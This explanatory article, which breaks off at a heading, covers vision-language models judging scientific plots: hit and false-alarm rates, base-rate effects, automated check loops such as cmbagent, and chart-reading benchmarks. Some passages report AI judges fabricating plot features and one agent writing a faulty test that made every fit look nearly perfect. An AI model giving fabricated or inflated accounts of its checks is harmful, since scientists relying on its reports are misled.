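# Vision-language models as judges of scientific plots: how often they catch real anomalies and how often they invent them

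## What a plot judge does and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (VLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It acts as a plot judge when a user asks it for a verdict on a scientific plot, such as whether the figure is acceptable, whether it shows an anomaly, or which of several results is better. An anomaly is a feature of a plot that departs from what the stated model, reference or text predicts. It can be caused by a bug in the analysis or a real effect in the data.

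A plot judge is useful if it catches most of the real anomalies without inventing so many that the real ones are hard to find. A single score can easily hide a failure on one of these two requirements.

### From pixels to tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder typically cuts the image into a grid of small squares, or patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers then mix information between patches. The language model works from the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, rather than from the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail missing from the tokens, however well it reasons.

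Many systems shrink large images before the encoder processes them, which can remove detail. Early VLMs resized every image to one fixed size, according to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026). Current services allow far higher resolution but still limit it. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page says that Claude 4.7 and later models shrink an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449. At that scale, a line three pixels wide becomes about two pixels wide. Google's *Media resolution* page gives a default of roughly 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shrinks a 2048-pixel square to 1600 pixels a side at "high" detail and leaves it unchanged at "original".

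The encoder also loses fine detail. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) examined the encoder of the model Qwen3.8, which merges each two-by-two block of 16-pixel patches into one token covering 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder produces nearly the same token for a fine striped pattern and for that pattern with light and dark swapped. Shown a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, the model counted three when the stripes spanned two tokens at the original size. It counted four when the photograph was enlarged four times and the stripes spanned eight tokens, even though the enlargement added no information. Error bars, tick labels and thin dashed lines in a plot can easily be as small as those stripes.

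### Reading, flagging and ranking

A plot judge's most basic job is to read the plot and report what it shows, such as an axis label, the position of a peak or whether a curve rises. This doesn't require deciding whether the plot is right. To flag an anomaly, the judge must also compare the plot with some expectation. In scoring or ranking, the judge grades a result or picks the best of several, even when nothing is wrong with any of them.

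*Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes an automated research system with a plot judge that reads, flags and ranks. One figure showed the power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, which describes how strongly the oldest light in the universe varies in temperature at different angular scales. The judge read the figure when it saw that the first peak was near 900 on the horizontal axis. It then flagged the figure by sending it back for correction, because theory puts that peak near 220. In another task, it ranked five candidate fits to the same spectral line by comparing them and choosing one.

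*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the usual forms of ranking: a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, a choice between two answers (sometimes with ties allowed), and an ordering of a whole batch.

The jobs depend on one another, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A model can read the peak at 900 correctly and still pass the plot because it does not know where the peak should be. It can also know the theory but misread the axis. A judge that reliably picks the better of two fits may still pass two bad ones, because comparing them does not require deciding whether either is acceptable.

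### Three ways to be wrong

A judge misses an anomaly when it passes a plot that contains a real one, and it raises a false alarm when it flags a sound plot.

A judge can raise a false alarm even when it reads the plot correctly. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) includes a plot of residuals, the differences between observed values and the values that a regression model fits, in which the points form a triangle, wide on one side and narrow on the other. The regression model is correct, and the triangle comes from the skewed distribution of the predictors. But the same shape often means that the size of the random errors varies, which would violate the model's assumptions. Even a standard statistical test for uneven spread rejects the plot, with a p-value of 0.046. A judge that reports the triangle as a defect has described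 the shape accurately but is wrong about what it means.

A judge fabricates when it reports a value, label, trend or feature that the plot does not show. This can cause a false alarm on a sound plot, or a correct verdict for a fabricated reason on a defective one, which is harder to spot. For example, a judge might reject a spectrum with a misplaced peak because "the error bars are missing" when they are plainly there. Anyone who records only verdicts will count this as a success, but the judge's explanation won't lead a scientist to the misplaced peak.

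*Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a VLM can reach a correct final answer through intermediate details that are not in the image, so accuracy on final answers does not establish that its reasoning was faithful to the image. A plot judge's flag should therefore count as a hit only if the stated reason identifies the actual anomaly. Scoring this way takes more work because someone has to read the reasons.

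### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plots, 20 contain a real anomaly. The judge flags 90% of the anomalous plots and 10% of the sound ones. Each plot falls into one of four cells.

| | Anomaly present | No anomaly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the plot | 18 (true positives, TP) | 98 (false positives, FP) | 116 |
| Judge passes the plot | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 882 (true negatives, TN) | 884 |
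| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, which other fields call recall or sensitivity, is the share of anomalous plots that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plots that it flags. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged plots that contain an anomaly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, an average that stays low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

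The last measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects agreement for chance, because two raters who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the plots. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give the formula in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* as kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the judge flags 11.6% of plots and 2% are truly anomalous, so chance agreement is 0.116 × 0.02 + 0.884 × 0.98, or about 0.87. Observed agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of about 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

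Here are the measures for the same judge on two collections of plots, one in which 2% of the plots are anomalous, as above, and one in which half are.

| Measure | Formula | 2% anomalous | 50% anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.26 | 0.90 |
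| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all plots | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The judge has not changed between the two columns. Only the mix of plots has.

### Why most flags can be false

The share of all inspected plots that really contain an anomaly is the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the link between the base rate and precision. The probability that a flagged plot is anomalous equals the probability that a plot is both anomalous and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. A share h × b of all plots are anomalous and flagged, and a share f × (1 − b) are sound and flagged, so:

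precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 2% of plots contain an anomaly (b = 0.02), and the judge flags 90% of those (h = 0.90) and 10% of the rest (f = 0.10). The share of flags that are correct is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Per 1,000 plots, the judge raises 18 true flags and 98 false ones, so a scientist who checks every flag will find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

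When anomalies are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the judge caught every anomaly but its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, precision would rise only to 17%, because it would still raise 98 false flags. For half of all flags to be real at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%.

A long checklist makes false alarms more likely. If a judge checks each plot against ten criteria and wrongly fails 1% of sound plots on each criterion, independently of the others, nearly 10% of sound plots will fail at least one.

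The same arithmetic has caused trouble in medicine. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) describe an approved algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs, with a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, 63% of its flags are false. They add that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of around 50%, mainly to keep sample sizes manageable. Precision measured in such a study does not carry over to the hospital, just as precision measured on a balanced benchmark of plots does not carry over to a laboratory's daily output.

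Hit rate and false-alarm rate carry over to a new set of plots, at least as far as the formulas go, because each uses only one column of the two-by-two table. This assumes that the new anomalies are about as conspicuous as the old ones and that the new sound plots are about as easy to misjudge.

### Why accuracy and F1 are not enough

Accuracy doesn't show how often a judge catches real anomalies or how often it invents them, because it counts both kinds of correct verdict together. On the 1,000 plots above, a judge that passed every plot without looking would score 98%, while the working judge scores 90%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound plots passed, ranks the working judge higher. But Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn that it can still be very high for a model that produces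 many false positives on imbalanced data. In the example, balanced accuracy is 90% even though the judge wrongly flags 98 sound plots.

F1 is better than accuracy when anomalies are rare, and Klontzas and colleagues recommend it for such cases. Its formula contains no true negatives, so a large number of easy passes cannot inflate it. But F1 still combines missed anomalies and false alarms into one number. The judge in the example, which raises many false alarms, has an F1 of 0.26. A judge that raises none but catches only 3 of the 20 anomalies has the same F1, so a reader who sees only that score cannot tell which kind of error the judge makes more often.

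If the test set contains only anomalous plots, the false-alarm rate is undefined because there are no sound plots to flag. Any judge that flags at least one plot has 100% precision, and a judge that flags every plot also has perfect accuracy and a perfect F1 score. Such a test can measure the hit rate, but a high hit rate means little until someone also tests the judge on null plots, which come from data known to contain no anomaly.

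Kappa also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how common each answer is. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two hypothetical tables in which a pair of raters agree on 85% of cases. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, but 0.32 in the one where "yes" dominates. A low kappa on a lopsided collection may therefore reflect the collection as much as the judge, and comparing kappas from collections with different base rates is risky. Publishing the table's four cells avoids the problem because readers can compute every measure from them.

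### What counts as the truth

All these formulas assume that somebody knows which plots are anomalous. There are three common ways to settle that, and they can disagree.

The cleanest way to know whether a plot contains an anomaly is to plant one, by putting a known defect or effect into the plot on purpose. Gandhi and colleagues did something similar for their spectral line. They generated the data from a model that they did not reveal to the system, so they knew the right answer. However, a planted anomaly may be too easy to spot, or too faint for anyone to see. Li and colleagues deal with faintness by computing a distance between the residuals that a fitted model produces and those that a correct model would produce. A distance like this measures the size of a defect, so a tester can report hit rates separately for large and small defects.

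Experts can label real plots, including those with defects that nobody would have thought to plant. But experts make mistakes, and when anomalies are rare, even a low error rate can greatly distort a judge's measured hit rate. Suppose experts correctly label all 20 anomalous plots in the example but mislabel 1% of the sound ones. That adds about 10 false anomalies to the 20 real ones. A flawless judge would pass those 10 plots, so its measured hit rate would be 67%.

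A majority vote among several people reduces the effect of individual mistakes. It suits questions of preference, such as which of two figures is clearer, where there may be no correct answer beyond what people prefer. But a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label, so agreement among the voters is worth reporting too. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes, however, that kappa's problem with lopsided data affects all measures of its type.

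A vote cannot remove an error that most of the voters share. A panel looking at the triangular residual plot could well vote that the model is faulty. If a judge also flagged the plot, the panel's label would count this as a hit, even though it is a false alarm given the process that generated the data.

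## Placing the judge in an automated analysis

A scientist who reads a judge's report can ignore a bad flag. In an automated analysis, software may rewrite code or launch new experiments in response to the flag before anyone sees it. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on what the software does in response.

### How cmbagent checks a plot

Gandhi and colleagues built their plot judge into cmbagent, a system in which AI agents work together to plan a research task, write the code and run it. According to *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (2025), cmbagent also produces the results for Denario, a larger system that turns a description of data into a manuscript.

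Gandhi and colleagues first had to decide when to check the work. An intermediate step is hard to assess without knowing where the analysis is going, and a check at the very end doesn't reveal where an error arose. They chose to check each new plot, because known science limits what a plot should look like. The check has four steps:

1. The coding agents produce a plot. When the aim is to catch errors, they add visual aids such as a panel of residuals or a theoretical curve.
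2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the task and writes a rubric, the list of criteria for this plot.
3. A VLM compares the image with the rubric, without seeing the code.
4. The VLM returns a one-word verdict, which determines which agent acts next.

Three parts of the rubric (clarity, completeness and presentation) are the same for every plot. GPT-4o writes the fourth, scientific accuracy, separately for each plot. It lists features with their expected positions and explains what a deviation would mean. The rubric has to replace a correct answer, because a running analysis has no reference figure like those in benchmarks such as AstroVisBench. Gandhi and colleagues therefore instruct GPT-4o to include only features it is confident about.

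Even so, a rubric can be wrong. The prompt for writing it contains a worked example about star clusters that links an unusually blue "turnoff" (the point where ageing stars leave the main sequence) to a higher metal content, which actually makes the turnoff redder. If GPT-4o made a similar mistake about an expected value, the judge would flag a sound plot even if it read the image correctly.

cmbagent runs in one of two modes. In correction mode, the verdict is "continue" or "retry". After a "retry", a debugging agent reads the code alongside the judge's list of problems and proposes fixes. The coding agents apply them, and the judge checks the new plot, until one passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

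In discovery mode, the verdict is "continue" or "explore". If it is "explore", another agent, which never sees images, designs three to five experiments and picks a metric for comparing them. One of the experiments is always the original analysis. The VLM then looks at the results and chooses a winner.

A false "explore" mostly wastes computing time, since the original analysis can still be selected. A false "retry" is more dangerous because it sends correct code to a debugger whose prompt calls for fixes and includes no option to reject the judge's feedback.

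### A spectrum scaled twice

The case study for correction mode is the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. The horizontal axis shows the multipole ℓ, which is larger for smaller angles on the sky. The raw power at each multipole is C, and cosmologists usually plot D = ℓ(ℓ+1)C/2π. The task was to compute this curve with CAMB, a standard cosmology program.

The judge placed the first peak near ℓ = 900 instead of 220. It also reported that the curve was orders of magnitude too high (the rubric gave the first peak a height of about 5,600 square microkelvins) and that the later peaks had the wrong relative heights. It returned "retry". The debugger then found that the CAMB function already returns D, and that line 29 of the script had multiplied by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π a second time. With that line corrected, the plot passed.

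The judge was probably wrong that the first peak had moved to ℓ = 900. The second multiplication raises the curve about 7,700-fold at ℓ = 220 but about 105,000-fold near ℓ = 810, where the third peak belongs. The third peak is normally less than half as tall as the first, but here it would be about six times taller. The first peak had become small relative to the third, and the judge most likely mistook a later peak for it. The mistake did no harm, because the debugger had the code and could look for a cause that explained all the symptoms.

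### A spectral line with a dip

For discovery mode, Gandhi and colleagues generated a spectral line with self-absorption, in which gas absorbs some of the light at the centre of the line. They gave cmbagent the data and the null hypothesis that the line was a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve.

After cmbagent fitted the single curve, the VLM noticed a dip at the centre of the data and a W-shaped pattern in the residuals, which reached 15 times the measurement error. It suggested either self-absorption or two separate sources of emission, and returned "explore". The system then fitted five models and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion:

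BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the model's highest likelihood. A lower BIC is better, so an extra parameter is justified only if it improves the fit enough to lower the BIC. The single Gaussian scored more than 6,000 points worse than the best models. Two models with a pair of emission peaks reproduced the double hump but not the dip. The self-absorption model and a hybrid with one more emission component both fitted well, but the hybrid's BIC was 17 points higher. The VLM correctly chose the self-absorption model.

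This example demonstrates the workflow well but gives little evidence about whether images help. Residuals of 15 standard errors would fail any reasonable goodness-of-fit test, and BIC alone could have identified the winning model. In Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark, all four text-only versions of cmbagent also solved this task.

### What the ten tasks measured

The benchmark has ten tasks: two on oscillators, three on spectral lines, two on epidemics and three on the microwave background. Each gives the system a null hypothesis and a dataset, and the system succeeds if it finds the feature that the null hypothesis leaves out. The results include one outcome per task for each version of the system.

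| Version | Tasks solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents alone (three models) | 2, 2 and 3 |
| cmbagent's planning, with one agent reading printed statistics (two models) | 4 and 5 |
| Full workflow, judge given text only (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5 and 5 |
| Full workflow, judge given images (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 and 8 |

The last two rows give the fairest test of vision, because the workflow and the judging model stay the same. With images, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three tasks that it failed with text, and it failed none that it had solved with text. An exact McNemar test uses only these disagreements. If images made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all three going the same way is p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. GPT-4o solved two tasks only with images and none only with text, so p = 0.5.

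The benchmark was too small to show whether Gemini does better with images than with text. Gemini failed five tasks with text, so even a perfect score with images would have given p = 0.06. The evidence for the system as a whole is somewhat stronger. GPT-4.1 solved two tasks when it wrote code on its own, and with the full workflow, including Gemini's vision, it solved those two and six more (p = 0.03). But that comparison doesn't separate the judge's contribution from the benefits of planning and specialised agents.

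Results on individual tasks suggest that the image judges have a real advantage. Only versions with images solved the oscillator whose frequency changes over time and the spectral line with hyperfine structure (several closely spaced components). Both anomalies leave a pattern that is easier to recognise in a plot than in a table of fit statistics. But at least two of the four text-only versions solved each of the other tasks that the image judges solved, so some of the image judges' lead could be luck in a single run.

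More seriously, the null hypothesis was false in all ten tasks, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. It does test whether the system can identify real anomalies, because a judge that always returned "explore" would still have had to find the right alternative. But the original analysis was never the right choice, and the benchmark included no null plots as a control to show how often the system correctly keeps it.

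BIC gives only partial protection against false discoveries. The oscillator datasets have 50 points, so the penalty for one extra parameter is ln 50, or about 3.9 BIC points. When the null hypothesis is true, fitting the noise with an extra parameter improves the fit by more than this penalty in roughly 5% of datasets. With four alternatives that each add one parameter, the chance that at least one scores better than a correct null hypothesis could be as high as 19%.

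### The cost of requiring every criterion

The prompt for correction mode includes the rule that "the plot will only be accepted if ALL criteria are met". Under this rule, each added criterion is another chance to reject a sound plot. If each of k criteria wrongly fails a share f of sound plots, independently of the others, the judge rejects a share 1 − (1 − f)^k of sound plots.

| Number of criteria | 1% false alarms on each | 5% false alarms on each |
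|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

With ten criteria, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to keep the total at 5%. Real criteria are not fully independent, since one misread axis can cause several to fail at once. This overlap lowers the total, but with ten criteria at 5% each, it could still be anywhere between 5% and 50%.

Running the check again does not fully solve the problem. If the rounds were independent, 94% of sound plots would pass within three rounds, but each rejection would give the coding agents another chance to break something. Repeated checks also give bad plots more chances to pass. If the judge misses a defect 10% of the time and the debugger never fixes it, the plot has a 27% chance of passing within three rounds.

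One remedy is to reject a plot only when at least two criteria fail. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of the time, this cuts false rejections from 40% to about 9%. But the judge then passes any defect that shows up under only one criterion, such as a wrong unit. It makes more sense to stop the analysis only for serious scientific failures and just record cosmetic complaints.

Gandhi and colleagues try to restrain the judge by telling it not to ask for extra annotations or request elements merely to complete the rubric. Whether this works is unknown, because the benchmark tested discovery mode and they report only the one case study for correction mode.

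### Figure checks in The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes machine-learning papers from start to finish. The system explores a branching tree of experiments and marks a branch as "buggy" if its code crashes. If the code runs, GPT-4o inspects the figures, and any issue it raises also marks the branch as buggy, so an unclear label gets the same status as a crash. The system may later try to debug the branch using GPT-4o's comments.

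The VLM checks the figures again when the system revises the manuscript. It receives each figure with its caption and the passages that refer to it, and looks for mismatches, poor clarity and figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the resulting manuscripts to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Their own review of that paper found a caption that misinterpreted the validation loss and a figure in which one model clearly outperformed another, although the text claimed otherwise. The VLM was supposed to catch such mismatches. The team also found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Checking the figures alone is unlikely to reveal this, because a plot doesn't show whether the accuracy is inflated.

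*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system, includes the same check. It lists duplicated figures among the system's common failures, even though the earlier version's VLM was meant to look for duplicates. Errors in finished papers show only what the judge missed, because figures it wrongly rejected never reach the paper.

### When the repair does the damage

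*When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring the harm from unnecessary rejections. Yang compared two VLM critics on 100 plotting tasks. One gave free-form advice, and the other described the figure and its mismatches with the request before writing repair instructions. Unlike cmbagent's judge, both could see the code.

The structured critic raised the average score for all three models, but the gain was clear only for Gemini 3 Flash, at 8.4 points (95% interval 5.3 to 11.6). For GPT-5.4-mini, scores rose by 8.5 points on tasks where the free-form critic had led to a poor figure, and fell by 3.2 on tasks where it had led to a middling one. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since Yang sorted the tasks by the free-form critic's results.

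Yang examined 17 cases that got worse and attributed 13 mainly to the decision to intervene or to the repair itself, and only three to misreading or misdiagnosing the figure. In one case, a minor complaint about the styling of a sunburst chart led to a failed repair that lowered the score by 76 points. Yang chose these cases for study, so the proportions may not hold in general. Still, they show that a judge that reads figures more accurately would not necessarily do less damage.

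Yang also tried letting the critic leave a figure alone. Among the good figures that had previously got worse, the average score rose from 76 to 79. But among the hard cases that the critic had previously improved, it fell from 75 to 63, because the critic now skipped or understated needed repairs. The overall average fell slightly.

Misreading matters more in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studies models that edit drawings written in the graphics language TikZ. In a sample of 138 rounds of feedback, the main causes of incorrect feedback were fabricated content and misunderstood instructions. This is compatible with Yang's finding about why figures got worse, because correct feedback can also make a figure worse if it prompts an unnecessary edit.

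### Image, numbers or both

A judge can look at the image, the numbers behind it or both. Numerical checks suit anything that can be written as a formula. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out particle-physics analyses and uses both kinds of check. One reviewing agent checks plots with code, without looking at the images. It raises a red flag for problems such as a negative event count, an efficiency outside the range from 0 to 1, or a fit that did not converge. The agent that settles disagreements between reviewers cannot downgrade these flags. Other reviewers assess the shapes of the distributions and whether the data match the simulation.

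But the code that computes a number can be wrong. In one of these analyses, the agent wrote a faulty goodness-of-fit test that made every fit look nearly perfect, with p around 0.99. After it switched to a standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly, at p = 0.065. In another, the first draft included the false claim that the data ruled out several simulations "at high significance". The automated reviewers traced the error to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and forced a revision.

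Numerical results can also cause false rejections. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes reported that an experiment had failed when only a single fit had failed. Its decisions became stable once it had to use the laboratory's own fitting routine, which retries the fit from different starting points.

Agents that read results as text can also be too trusting. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) inserted plausible but false results into simulated research projects and counted how often agents asked to repeat the study. This hit rate could fall below 50%, which Cui treats as worse than chance. However, the agents rarely asked to repeat a study with a genuine result. A judge that ignored the results would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so these agents did better than chance but were reluctant to object.

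Adding an image can help because a numerical test finds only the problem it was designed to find. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that a fit assumes a particular model and can fail without warning when that model is wrong, whereas a VLM may recognise a failure that nobody wrote a test for. Its benchmark of quantum-computer calibration plots shows that this ability depends heavily on the VLM. When asked whether a fit was reliable, unreliable or absent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 55. Newer models have since replaced both.

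Using both kinds of check still leaves the question of how to combine them. Suppose a numerical test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% joins the judge from the earlier 1,000-plot example, and their errors are independent. With 2% of plots anomalous, as before, the results are:

| Rule for flagging a plot | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image judge flags it | 90% | 10% | 16% |
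| Numerical test flags it | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Either flags it | 98% | 14.5% | 12% |
| Both flag it | 72% | 0.5% | 75% |

The "either" rule suits a system where a flag only triggers a closer look, as in cmbagent's discovery mode. When a flag directly causes a code change, the "both" rule is safer, although a clear violation, such as a negative event count, should be enough on its own to block the analysis.

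The figures in the last two rows depend on the two checks making different mistakes. On the triangular residual plot from Li and colleagues, a VLM that has learned how that shape is usually interpreted could easily make the same mistake as the standard test.

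## Checking that the model can read the plot

A model that looks at a plot can add to a numerical test only if it reads the plot correctly. Reading is also the easiest part of judging to test, because whoever made the plot knows the plotted values.

### What reading involves

To read a plot, a model has to find the axes, read their scales and units, and use the legend to match each curve or set of points to a data series. It can then estimate values, compare them and describe trends. Mistakes in the first steps carry over into the later ones. For example, a model that swaps two legend entries may describe both curves accurately but attribute each to the wrong experiment.

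Estimating a value means comparing a point with the tick marks on either side of it. If the point lies a fraction s of the way from a tick at v₁ to the next tick at v₂, its value is:

- v₁ + s(v₂ − v₁) on a linear axis
- v₁ × (v₂/v₁)^s on a logarithmic axis

A point halfway between ticks at 10 and 100 has a value of 55 on a linear axis but about 32 on a logarithmic one. A model that overlooks the logarithmic scale will therefore overestimate the value by 74%, even if it locates the point perfectly. Small errors in position can also cause large errors in value on a logarithmic axis. If each factor of ten takes up 200 pixels, an error of 32 pixels (the width of one visual token in Qwen3.8) changes the value by about 45%.

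Small errors in reading a plot can become large errors in the values calculated from it. *MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) contains 137 textbook problems in materials science that come with figures. One figure plots the logarithm of a diffusion coefficient, which describes how fast atoms of one metal spread through another, against inverse temperature. The slope of the line gives an activation energy, and extending the line to zero inverse temperature gives a constant called the pre-exponential factor. Yoshitake and colleagues allow each of two readings from the line to vary by 0.1. The activation energy can then be anywhere from 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol, a range of about 7%, but the pre-exponential factor can vary more than fourfold. If a judge estimated that factor from the plot and got twice the value in the text, flagging the difference could easily be a false alarm,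 even if the judge read the plot as well as an expert.

### Scores on figures from research papers

Wang, Xia and colleagues built the benchmark CharXiv in 2024 because earlier benchmarks often used oversimplified charts and template questions, which made models look better than they were. CharXiv has 2,323 charts from real papers. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, each chart in the 1,000-chart validation set has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. Descriptive questions cover basic elements, such as an axis label, while reasoning questions require the model to combine several, for instance to work out which of two curves falls faster after they cross.

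The gap between descriptive and reasoning questions was large at first. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions. People scored 92.1% and 80.5%.

Models have since caught up. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, publishes 2026 scores on the original benchmark and its own extended version.

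| Model | Original CharXiv | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

All four models are at or above the human scores on the original version, but they score 9 to 12 points lower on the extended version, where they are practically tied. Mercor does not explain how it extended the benchmark, so the new questions may be harder. Or the models may have seen some of the public questions in training. Either way, a scientist shouldn't expect a score of 94% on new figures.

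### Questions that require looking

A model can answer many chart questions by copying out the labels and numbers and reasoning from that text. This doesn't work for questions such as which two of six curves have the most similar shape. *ChartMuseum* (2025) includes an experiment with synthetic charts and questions that can be answered only by visual reasoning. As the charts became more complex, models' accuracy fell sharply but people's did not.

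The main ChartMuseum benchmark has 1,162 expert-written questions about charts from 184 sources. People scored 93%, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Models did much worse on questions that relied mainly on visual reasoning than on those that relied mainly on text. This is a concern for a plot judge because many anomalies are shapes that are hard to describe until somebody has noticed them, such as the W-shaped residuals in cmbagent's spectral line.

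ChartMuseum is getting easy as well. Surge AI, another data company, reports that several models score above 80% and that many of the remaining misses seem to come from errors in the answer key. In 2026 it released a harder benchmark, Chartography, with 100 tasks written by people who use these kinds of charts at work. The charts include survival curves, contour maps, wind roses and Bode plots, which show how a system responds at different frequencies. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer based on how precisely a person can read the chart.

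The best model on Surge AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 42.6% for that model when it works from the image alone. With only 100 tasks, the difference could easily be chance. Both models have successors, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision, so the newest models may do better.

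A model can score near 43% even when most of its individual readings are right, because many of the tasks chain several readings together and one bad reading can ruin the answer. If a task needs four independent readings and the model gets each right 81% of the time, it will solve 0.81⁴, or about 43%, of such tasks. A judge that checks a long derivation against a plot faces the same problem.

When a model is used to judge plots, the kinds of mistakes it makes matter more than its total score. In one diagram of material flows, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. A judge with this weakness would probably miss a faint second peak. Models also followed the right curve but misread its height, in one case placing a peak two gridlines too low. This error can make a normal plot look anomalous. The models did especially badly on three-dimensional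 surfaces, where none of them used the projected gridlines that help people read the heights.

Models made some errors because they didn't know a convention. In one task, the curve on an engineering chart did not extend down to the flow in question. Standard practice is to use the lowest plotted value, but most models extrapolated past the end of the curve. Scientific fields have many such conventions that a judge would need to know.

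### Which encodings models read well

A chart can represent a number by position, length, size or colour. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, tested these encodings separately. They drew each of 1,000 small datasets (at most five points) as 14 types of chart. Models then performed ten tasks on each chart, from retrieving one value (to within 5%) to putting all the points in order. People find tasks like these very easy.

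The strongest of the four models in the main test was GPT-4o. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the chart represented the values.

| Encoding of each value | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length | 17.6% |
| Colour | 21.1% |
| Size | 22.6% |
| Position | 41.2% |
| Length and position | 22.9% |
| Size and position | 24.4% |
| Length, size and position, as in an ordinary bar | 53.4% |
| Length, size, position and colour | 27.7% |

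People judge lengths more accurately than areas, but GPT-4o did no better with length than with size. Adding cues often made it less accurate, even though every cue in a combined chart carries the same value and a reader who understood position could ignore the rest. Its accuracy fell from 41% with position alone to 23% when the chart also used length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to read familiar kinds of chart but had not learned the underlying encodings well enough to apply them to new combinations.

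Printed numbers helped a great deal, and GPT-4o reached 85% on bar charts that had them. Even with printed numbers, it scored only 69% on pie charts of the same data. Most scientific plots don't print their values, so a test on annotated business charts will make a judge look better than it is.

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong reading, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the reading is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 both read one value as 0.411 in all ten attempts, when the correct value was 0.763.

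These models are old, and a current model would probably score much higher on five-point charts. The finding that good performance on one kind of plot may not carry over to another matters more than the specific percentages. Gyarmati, Klaffenböck and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Visualizations Like Humans?*, found similarly uneven performance on 305 figures from visualization research. They gave 13 models definitions of the main encodings and asked which ones each figure used. The models recognised bars, lines and points moderately well but often misidentified grids, networks, colour encodings and surfaces. Larger models were not consistently better. The models could decline to answer but rarely did, and often gave a wrong category instead.

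Heat maps therefore need their own reading test, even if the model reads line plots well. Gyarmati and colleagues suggest showing people the plot that suits them and giving the model a different plot of the same data. A heat map, for example, could come with line plots of a few slices through it.

### Answering from memory

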